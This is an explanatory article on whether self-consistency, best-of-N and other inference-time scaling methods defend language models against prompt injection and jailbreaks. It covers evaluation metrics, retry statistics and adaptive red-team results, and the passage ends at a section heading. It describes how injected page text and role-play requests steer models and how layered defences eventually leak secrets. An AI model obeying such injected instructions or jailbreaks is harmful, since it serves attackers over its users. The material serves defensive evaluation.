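# Comparing self-consistency, best-of-N and other inference-time scaling methods for the security and reliability of language models

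## What inference-time scaling is and what attacks it is asked to stop

Inference-time scaling means using more computation to produce a language model's answer without changing the model. A language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set during training. Inference is running the trained model. Instead of training a larger model, someone who wants better answers can do more work on each request by drawing several answers and choosing one, searching through partial answers, or letting the model write a longer stretch of reasoning first. Many researchers call this test-time scaling. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists the quantities a user can increase, including the number of samples, the depth of a search and the rounds of checking.

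Researchers developed most of these methods to help models answer more maths, programming and exam questions correctly. Some have since tried them as a defence against people who want a model to misbehave. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. Whether methods that reduce a model's ordinary mistakes also reduce those caused by an attacker depends on how the mistakes arise, and therefore on how a model produces an answer.

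### Sampling and temperature

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

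$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time, at least under controlled conditions. If a program instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, its answers vary between runs, and each complete answer is called a sample.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support assistant has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table shows their probabilities at three temperatures. The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities in each row, which is the chance that two independent draws pick the same token.

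| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for details | Deny the request | Two draws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so repeated samples differ more. It doesn't change how the moves rank, so looking up the order is still the most likely move in every row.

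One different token early on can change everything after it, because the model computes all later scores from text that includes that token. An assistant that begins by looking up the order goes on to discuss what it found, but one that begins with a question has to wait for the customer's reply. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> possible continuations of twenty tokens. Two samples can therefore easily differ in wording and still reach the same conclusion.

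### Ways of spending more computation

Liu and colleagues consider worked examples in the prompt arguably the oldest method. For instance, a user who wants a model to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable can first show it a few correctly labelled reviews. The examples lengthen the prompt, so each answer takes more computation, and they make the task clearer than an instruction alone would.

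With chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to show its working as well as the answer. Asked how many cars are in a car park if there were three and two more arrive, the model writes 3 + 2 = 5 before answering 5. The model uses the steps it has already written when it computes the next token, so later steps can build on earlier ones.

In iterative refinement, the model writes a draft, then repeatedly criticises and rewrites it. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, describe stopping the loop either when the model finds nothing left to fix or after a set number of rounds. Because the same model writes both the draft and the critique, a mistake it misses when criticising stays in the final version.

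Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method draws N samples and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning in each sample. It needs no second model or extra training, but it only works with answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or labels. For free text, Liu and colleagues adapt the method by grouping samples with similar meanings and returning the one nearest the centre of the largest group.

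Best-of-N also draws N samples, but it uses a reward model, which is a model trained to give answers numerical scores. The system returns the sample with the highest score. Some systems instead use a judge model, which is a language model instructed to compare the candidates. The selector is whatever picks the final answer, whether a vote, a reward model or a judge. An attack technique is also called best-of-N, but the method described here is used by whoever runs the model.

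Tree search scores answers before they are finished. Voting and best-of-N generate every sample to the end, even one that went wrong in its first line, and *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this waste as the reason for using search. In beam search, the simpler method, the system might keep four partial chains of reasoning, extend each in four ways, score the sixteen results and keep the best four, repeating this until the chains reach an answer. Monte Carlo tree search extends one branch at a time. It chooses the branch by adding a bonus for branches it has seldom visited to each branch's average score so far, and after each extension it uses the new score to update the averages of the steps that led there. Both methods need a scorer that can judge unfinished work, such as a process reward model, which is a reward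 model built for this purpose. If the scorer misjudges an early step, the search may discard a path that would have led to the right answer.

Longer reasoning in models trained for it is the most recent method in wide use. Developers trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to produce long chains of reasoning without a special prompt. Users can often adjust the length of this reasoning. The Qwen3 models, for example, have explicit "thinking" modes and controls on the reasoning budget (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains a cruder control called budget forcing. The program prolongs the reasoning by blocking the marker that would end it, and may also add the word "Wait". It shortens the reasoning by inserting that marker early.

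Most of these methods are either parallel or sequential. Parallel methods, such as self-consistency and best-of-N, run independent computations and combine them at the end. Sequential methods, such as chain-of-thought, refinement and longer reasoning, make later computation depend on earlier computation. Tree search mixes the two, which is why *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate class for hybrids. The survey also has a separate class for "internal" scaling, where training has built the longer reasoning into the model.

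Parallel samples can be generated at the same time, so the user need not wait N times as long, but the approach takes a lot of computation on problems that the model rarely solves, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out. A model that solves a given problem once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred samples, on average, to produce a correct answer, and the selector must still recognise it. A single long chain puts all the computation into one answer. Hariri and colleagues see a weakness in this, because the model has to correct any early misconception later in the same chain, with no alternative answer to choose instead. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that how well each approach works depends heavily on the difficulty of the prompt, so neither is better for all tasks.

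Selecting an answer by counting votes uses no further model tokens, but using a judge model can take as many tokens as generating another answer. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) emphasises this difference, which is hidden when methods are compared by N alone.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's author has added a line telling any language model that processes it to output only the word "marigold". If the assistant outputs "marigold" instead of a summary, the author has carried out a prompt injection. A real attacker would choose a more harmful output, such as a link to a malicious site or a false verdict on a rival's product.

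In a jailbreak, a user gets round a model's training. For example, a company trains its chatbot never to swear, but a user gets it to swear by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. This attack uses only the user's own text.

Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. By his definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text.

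Prompt injections and jailbreaks differ in which text the attacker writes. In a prompt injection, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request are both legitimate, and the attacker controls only the data. In Liu and colleagues' formal definition, the model receives a target instruction s<sub>t</sub> followed by data, and the attacker, who cannot change s<sub>t</sub>, contaminates the data so that the response completes an injected task instead of the target task. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and writes the request itself. In both cases, the defender controls the developer's instructions, the temperature, the number of samples and the selector, but the attacker may still know what they are. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every detail of the defence, including the weights of the judge model.

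The right answer also depends on the attack. Under prompt injection, it is the summary of the tomato page that the user still wants, whereas under a jailbreak it is usually a refusal. A selector that picks the sample that best carries out the user's request can therefore help against prompt injection but do harm against a jailbreak.

Prompt injection is possible because of the token-by-token process described above. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, with no reliable barrier between instructions and data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the data or train the model to prioritise instructions, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection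 is not SQL injection* treats such measures as an overlay on a technology that does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The NCSC calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf.

### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

Self-consistency relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. In their example, a problem about selling eggs, two samples reach the correct $18 by different routes, while a third makes a mistake and gets a different answer. A mistake can lead to almost any answer, so wrong answers tend to scatter, and the right answer can win the vote even if fewer than half of the samples reach it. Similarly, best-of-N works only if at least one sample avoids the error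 and the reward model prefers that sample.

The hypothesis holds only roughly, even without an attacker, because many samples sometimes contain the same mistake from the same cause, a shared error. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that one plausible wrong option on a multiple-choice question can attract most of the samples. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples only strengthens the vote for it, the effect that gives *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) its title. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match.

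An attacker produces shared errors on purpose. The N samples are independent only in their random draws, because they all start from the same input, and the attacker has written part of it. In the support assistant example, if a sentence in the customer's file raises the score for denying the request from −1 to 5, the probability of denial at temperature 1 rises from 2% to 89%. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers it only to 63%, still a majority. Drawing a thousand samples instead of ten would estimate that 63% more precisely but would not change it.

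This is Liu and colleagues' central criticism of the existing methods, which they say assume errors that are "independent and benign". However, the damage depends on how far the attack shifts the distribution. If the sentence had swayed only a fifth of the samples, an ordinary vote would probably have discarded them. An attacker can cause a shared error on a page that the model would otherwise summarise correctly every time, and can choose what the wrong answer will be, whereas accidental shared errors arise only on questions where the model already leans the wrong way.

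Jailbreaks fit the same pattern more loosely. Ten replies from the swearing pirate all break the rule, but they may not share a sentence. A program that compares wording would count them as disagreement, even though the developer only cares whether they break the rule.

Reliability and security need separate evidence. Reliability means giving right answers on ordinary inputs, and an average over typical cases measures it well. Security means behaving correctly while someone is trying to cause the wrong result, and that person does not pick inputs at random. Suppose a summariser fails on one page in a thousand, always because of the same odd phrase. That is good reliability, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it on every page he owns and make the summariser fail on all of them. Conversely, a program that prints the same sentence whatever it receives is immune to prompt injection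 but useless. Researchers who show that twenty samples beat one on mathematics problems have measured reliability. To support a claim about security, they would have to test the same method on inputs that an attacker has written.

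## Setting up a fair comparison

An attacker's text can reach a model by several routes, and the route affects the result. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model with attacks typed straight into the chat, about 0.05% of them worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average success rate of 3.77% when testers hid instructions in material processed by an agent, which is a model that acts through other software, for example by sending email or running commands. The two tests used different attacks, so the route may not explain the whole gap. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

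Anyone comparing defences should therefore first fix which text the attacker writes, what he knows about the defence, what he sees of the output and how often he can try. The author of a poisoned web page may never see a model's summary of it, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak reads every refusal and can rephrase. For methods that draw several samples, the comparison should also fix whether the attacker sees all of them or only the selected answer, since he could learn from the discarded ones how close he came.

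### The user's task and the attacker's

Liu and colleagues tested SecInfer on both closed tasks, such as sorting news articles into four topics, and open ones, such as answering questions about a story. Comparing methods only on closed tasks favours self-consistency, because answers to these tasks are easy to count.

The attacker's task also needs to be chosen carefully. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) criticise several teams for testing their defences mainly against one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. A model can learn to ignore that instruction and still obey others.

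Averages over many injected tasks can also mislead, because they count harmless and damaging tasks equally. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script was among the more successful tasks and also among the more damaging. A defence that stopped only the harmless email would lower the average success rate without preventing any of the serious attacks.

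Jailbreak tests must use requests that the model ought to refuse, because otherwise a model gets a bad score for properly answering acceptable ones. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two.

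### Three measures

Liu and colleagues use three measures, which suit any comparison of defences against prompt injection. Let D be the whole defended system, including its selector. It receives an instruction s<sub>i</sub> with clean data x<sub>i</sub>, or with data x′<sub>i</sub> that contains an attack. The right answer to the user's task is r<sub>i</sub> and the answer the attacker wants is e<sub>i</sub>. A scoring function u compares two answers and gives a number between 0 and 1. With n clean inputs and m attacked ones,

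$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u\big(D(s_i,x_i),\,r_i\big)$$

$$UA = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u\big(D(s_i,x'_i),\,r_i\big)$$

$$ASR = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u\big(D(s_i,x'_i),\,e_i\big)$$

U is utility without attack, UA is utility under attack and ASR is the attack success rate. On multiple-choice questions, u is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so all three are simple percentages. On summaries, u is often a measure of word overlap, so the ASR formula no longer gives the share of attacks that worked. Jia and colleagues call it an "attack success value" for that reason. Averaging the two kinds of score produces a number with no clear meaning.

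UA and ASR need not add up to 100%, because a system under attack can do something that neither the user nor the attacker wanted. Invented figures for four summarisers show why ASR alone misleads.

| System | U | UA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 30% | 65% |
| Refuses every request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses any page that looks suspicious | 82% | 5% | 2% |
| Usually finishes the user's task despite the attack | 88% | 80% | 8% |

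The system that refuses everything has the best ASR but is useless. Choosing between the last two depends on how much harm a successful attack does. If it empties a bank account, an ASR of 2% is better than 8% even if many summaries are lost, but someone summarising product reviews would probably prefer the last system.

For jailbreaks, UA adds little information beyond ASR, because the right answer under attack is usually a refusal, which makes UA roughly 100% minus ASR. A system that refuses everything scores perfectly on both. U is the only one of the three metrics that detects this, and it should be measured on harmless requests that include some resembling harmful ones.

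A fair comparison also needs an absolute measure of utility. Some developers report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the defended model's answers to those of a reference model. Jia and colleagues object that a defended and an undefended model can have similar win rates while both perform badly, particularly if the reference model is weak. When they measured accuracy on tasks with known answers, they found that two defences that retrain the model, StruQ and SecAlign, had considerably reduced its general ability.

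Some defences raise an alarm instead of answering. The judge in SecInfer, for example, can reject every candidate. Evaluating such systems requires two error rates, the share of clean inputs they reject and the share of attacked inputs they accept. Developers often report only AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Jia and colleagues found detectors with high AUCs that still made many errors of one or both kinds, because a detector in use has to use one threshold. Even a detector that rejects only 3% of clean inputs would turn away 300 pages a day at a service that handles 10,000 clean pages daily.

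### Errors in the scoring

Someone, or more often some model, must decide whether each attack succeeded. Suppose that this scorer correctly flags a share t of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures. If the true rate is A, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

$$tA + f(1-A)$$

In one example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on each. But the scorer flags 90% of real successes and 30% of failures on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other, so the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%.

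When the true ASR is low, false alarms outnumber real successes. With a true ASR of 1%, t = 90% and f = 3%, the measured ASR is almost 4%, and about three-quarters of the apparent successes are false alarms.

Inference-time methods produce different kinds of text, and the scorer's error rate may differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which the measured attack success rate fell as the tested model's answers grew longer, and they think changes in the scorer's error rate could plausibly explain it. A method that adds pages of reasoning might therefore look safer only because the scorer makes different errors on longer answers. They also cite evidence that judge models favour their own output. It would be wise to score a defence with a different model from the one that serves as its selector, since an attack that fools the selector may also fool the same model as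 scorer and go unrecorded. Checking a few hundred results by hand, separately for each method, would reveal differences in the scorer's error rate.

### Matching on computation

Matching methods on N alone ignores the compute used by the selector, which can be most of the total. A common approximation is that a model does about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for every token it reads or writes. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a 1,000-token request once and writes five 400-token answers processes 3,000 tokens. A judge that reads the request and all five answers processes another 3,000 tokens, and might write 50 more.

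| Method | Tokens handled | FLOPs, in trillions | Samples a vote could draw for the same FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,400 | 22 | 1 |
| Five answers and a vote | 3,000 | 48 | 5 |
| Five answers and an 8-billion-parameter judge | 6,050 | 97 | 12 |
| Five answers and a 70-billion-parameter judge | 6,050 | 475 | 71 |

With the large judge, about 90% of the computation goes into choosing between the answers. Comparing its results with a vote among five answers would credit the selection method with gains that might come from using ten times as much computation. The fair baseline is a vote among about seventy samples, or a single answer from a larger model.

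No single unit suits every comparison. Tokens are easy to count, but a token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes far more computation than one from an 8-billion-parameter model. FLOP estimates correct for that, although they leave out some work that grows with the length of the text. Outsiders also can't calculate them for a model whose size is secret. Liu and colleagues tested SecInfer on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open models, so a comparison across all four would have to use money, tokens or seconds.

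Running time depends on the hardware, and comparing methods by it favours parallel samples over a single long chain with the same number of tokens. Liu and colleagues report about 0.6 seconds per sample on a single GH200 processor, with N = 5 and an 8-billion-parameter judge, and describe the overhead as comparable to that of self-consistency. Anyone using slower hardware or longer documents would have to measure the time again. Buyers ultimately care about money, but prices can change even if the method stays the same.

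Evaluators should measure budgets in whichever unit is scarcest and report the other units alongside it. They should also run each method at several budgets, because a method that wins at N = 5 may lose at N = 50. The attacker should have the same budget against every method, since a defence attacked for an hour will look better than one attacked for a week.

### Retries

An ASR usually describes one attempt, but attackers can often try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability a, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − a)<sup>k</sup>, and at least one succeeds with probability

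$$1-(1-a)^k$$

An attacker makes k attempts, and the defender draws N new samples for each one. On each attempt, a is the chance that the defender selects the answer the attacker wanted. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)^k, which is 87% when a = 2% and k = 100.

Researchers sometimes compare attack success rates (ASRs) measured with different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an ASR of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first figure was based on 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the second was based on a single response. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 responses would be 98%.

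Published attack success rates rise with repeated attempts, though more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for two later models. The last column below shows the rates the formula predicts if attempts are independent.

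| Model and source | One attempt | Attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | about 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | about 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier) | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
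| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The main reason is that some requests are much easier targets than others. Suppose half the requests in a test have a 4% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is 2%, as before, but after 100 attempts at each request, only 49% of requests have had a successful attempt, because half of them never will. Attempts succeed early on the easy requests, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts. For a given average, such differences can only lower the curve.

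An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because his later attempts are better than his earlier ones. The formula therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a persistent attacker can achieve.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the differences between requests into a forecast. (The "best-of-N" in their title is the attacker's repeated sampling, so k replaces their N here.) They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k, this gives

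$$ASR(k) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The fraction in front is a constant, so α alone determines how fast the share of unbroken requests shrinks. If α is 0.4, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. If every request had the same 2% chance, practically none would survive. One sentence in the paper associates a small α with rapidly growing risk, but the formula implies the reverse.

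To test the forecast, Feng and colleagues ran three kinds of attack on two models, using 159 harmful requests and two scorers. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the retry formula, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed, when its true chance may be one in 500 per attempt. In one case the actual ASR was 75%, while the simpler method predicted 63% and the new one 74%.

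They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Two defences could change rank in the same way, so single-attempt ASRs may not identify the better one for a service that attackers can query repeatedly. The forecast holds only for the requests and the attack used to fit it, and it assumes an attacker who doesn't learn. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) derives a steeper curve for attacks strong enough that no request remains almost perfectly safe.

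Temperature complicates comparisons of methods that rely on varied samples. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at many sampling settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A test with one response per request would have missed this change, because the average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures.

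Companies don't report retries consistently. A VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 gave results at up to 100 or 200 attempts, depending on the test, while OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks. Readers can't use those numbers to rank the two models.

### What a reported zero means

If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

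$$(1-a)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 trials, the limit is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so 100 trials without a successful attack are weak evidence that the next 100 attempts would all fail.

The same calculation applies to published results in which no attack succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Liu and colleagues use 100 attacked inputs for each pairing of a user's task with an injected task. If none of the 100 attacks succeeds, the upper limit on that pairing's ASR is 3%, and if none succeeds across all eight injected tasks, the limit on their average ASR is about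 0.4%. Showing at the same confidence level that an ASR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the attacks the system will face. A hundred attempts on one web page reveal little about other pages. More seriously, real attackers don't choose their attacks at random from a tester's collection. Willison (2026) discussed a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed and wrote that they gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The formula would put the limit at 0.05%, but only for attempts like those 6,000.

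### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed collection of attacks against every system. It is easy to run and repeat, and it reveals defences that fail even against known attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) found that several published defences significantly reduced the ASR of basic static attacks, then tested those defences with attacks that adapt to them.

CAISI measured how much adapting attacks to a model can raise their success rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks better than its predecessor had, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the benchmark's tasks and holding out others for the final test. The best new attack succeeded on 81% of the held-out tasks against the unchanged model.

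An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, so a fair comparison needs a separate attack for each method. An attack tuned against an undefended model and reused against self-consistency and best-of-N would make both look more robust than they are. For best-of-N, the attacker should also be able to target the reward model. Liu and colleagues built six adaptive attacks against SecInfer, some aimed at its judge.

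An adaptive test that fails to break a model is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the testers may not have been good enough. A failure is stronger evidence when more people have spent more time trying. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model was successfully attacked at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. Testing strong models with attacks collected from weak ones is therefore likely to understate the risk.

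### Nine defences under sustained attack

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine configurations in April 2026 with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. They gave a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro three secrets in its standing instructions and switched off the model's own safety filters to isolate the effect of each defence. A second system built on the same model tried to extract the secrets through the chat, making ten attempts per round and using the replies to improve the next ten. The attacks therefore came from the user rather than from a poisoned web page, though Deep and colleagues call this prompt injection too.

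A program scored each reply from 0 to 1. Each secret in a reply added 0.3, and the chatbot's name and phrases copied from its instructions added less. Any score above 0 counted as a leak, and 0.9 or more counted as critical.

| Defence | First critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | Round 9 |
| Screening the input with fixed patterns and a classifier model | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | Round 49 |
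| Markers around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Stated priority of the developer's instructions over the user's | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | Round 277 |
| Filter on the output | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these except the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

A shorter test would have made the defence that broke in round 277 look safer. After 25 rounds, it had leaked in only 0.4% of cases, with a worst score of 0.05. Most defences leaked harmless fragments for a long time and then leaked everything in a single round.

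The output filter is ordinary application code that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks any that contains text from the developer's instructions. Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations that included the filter three more times each, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, and they don't explain the discrepancy. They conclude that application code must enforce security because the model under attack can't reliably do so.

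The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scorer both search for exact pieces of the same text, so the scorer is very unlikely to flag a reply that gets past the filter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model had reworded or disguised. They also didn't measure utility, so the number of legitimate replies that the filter would block is unknown. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells such testing and which the paper recommends.

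The claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also needs qualifying. Without the output filter, the combined defences leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst score was 0.10, too low for even one secret to have been revealed. Several imperfect layers together protected the secrets throughout the test.

None of the nine configurations drew several samples and chose among them, so any conclusions about inference-time scaling are inferred from related results. A reward model or judge reads candidate answers that the attacker's text has already influenced, and may itself be manipulated. The closest equivalent in the test was the classifier model that screened the input, which was the first defence to fail. Using a program to count votes removes that risk from the selection step, but the attacker can still manipulate the model that generates the samples. The output filter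 worked because it had a short list of strings to look for, and no such list exists for identifying a good summary. For tasks with a fixed set of permitted labels, a program can similarly discard any answer that isn't one of them.

A fair test should therefore measure the samples and the selector separately. If G is the event that at least one of the N samples is good, then

$$P(\text{good answer returned}) = P(G)\times P(\text{selector picks a good sample}\mid G)$$

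If G occurs on 90% of attacked inputs but the system returns a good answer on only 45%, the selector fails on half of the inputs where it could have succeeded, and drawing more samples may not help. If G occurs on only 45% of attacked inputs, even a perfect selector can't return a good answer on more than 45%.

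## Self-consistency: choosing by majority vote

Self-consistency, as Wang and colleagues defined it, is a vote on the final answers of N samples. If a<sub>i</sub> is the final answer in sample i, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when sample i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The answer with the most votes wins, even if it has fewer than half of them.

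### Turning answers into votes

Before counting votes, a program must decide which answers are the same. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". A program should also ignore formatting, so that $18 and 18.00 count as one answer. Estimates need some tolerance. For models that read values off charts, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, return the median of the numerical answers and count answers close enough to it as agreeing.

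Majority voting is easier to apply to multiple-choice questions because only a few answers are valid, though models sometimes answer outside the list. Althoubi found that one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test. Excluding responses that matched no option reduced the count to four.

Exact matching works badly on free text. Suppose five samples say "Paris", "Paris, France", "It is Paris", "Lyon" and "Lyon". Lyon wins with two votes if a program compares the strings, but Paris gets three if it groups answers by meaning. To do this, the program can convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers with similar embeddings. It can also use a language model to check whether two answers agree. Both methods can make mistakes. For example, "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "the drug is not safe in pregnancy" share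 nearly all their words, so a loose similarity threshold may merge them into one vote.

### Two possible answers

Suppose only two answers are possible and each sample is independently wrong with probability p. With an odd number of samples, the vote is wrong when more than half of them are:

$$P(\text{vote wrong}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

For N = 5, the probability that the vote is wrong is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, the sum of the probabilities of exactly three, four and five wrong samples. If p is 0.2, the terms are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, so the vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If p is 0.64, it is wrong about 75% of the time.

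| Chance that one sample is wrong | Vote of 5 wrong | Vote of 11 wrong | Vote of 21 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 75% | 83% | 91% |

Voting therefore makes a model give its usual answer to a question almost every time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, the result also depends on how widely the wrong samples are spread across the wrong answers. In the next table, each sample has a 36% chance of being right, as in the last row above, but the remaining 64% is divided among the wrong answers in different ways. The most common answer among five samples is chosen, with ties broken at random.

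| How the wrong 64% is divided | Lead of the right answer | Vote of 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer at 64% | −28 points | 75% |
| Two at 32% each | +4 points | 62% |
| Four at 16% each | +20 points | 52% |
| No two wrong samples ever match | +36 points | 35% |

Accuracy on a single sample therefore doesn't alone determine whether voting helps. These four models have the same accuracy, but a large enough vote would almost always be wrong for the model in the top row and almost always right for the other three.

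An attacker usually wants one particular output, which puts the model in the top row.

### How many samples a vote needs

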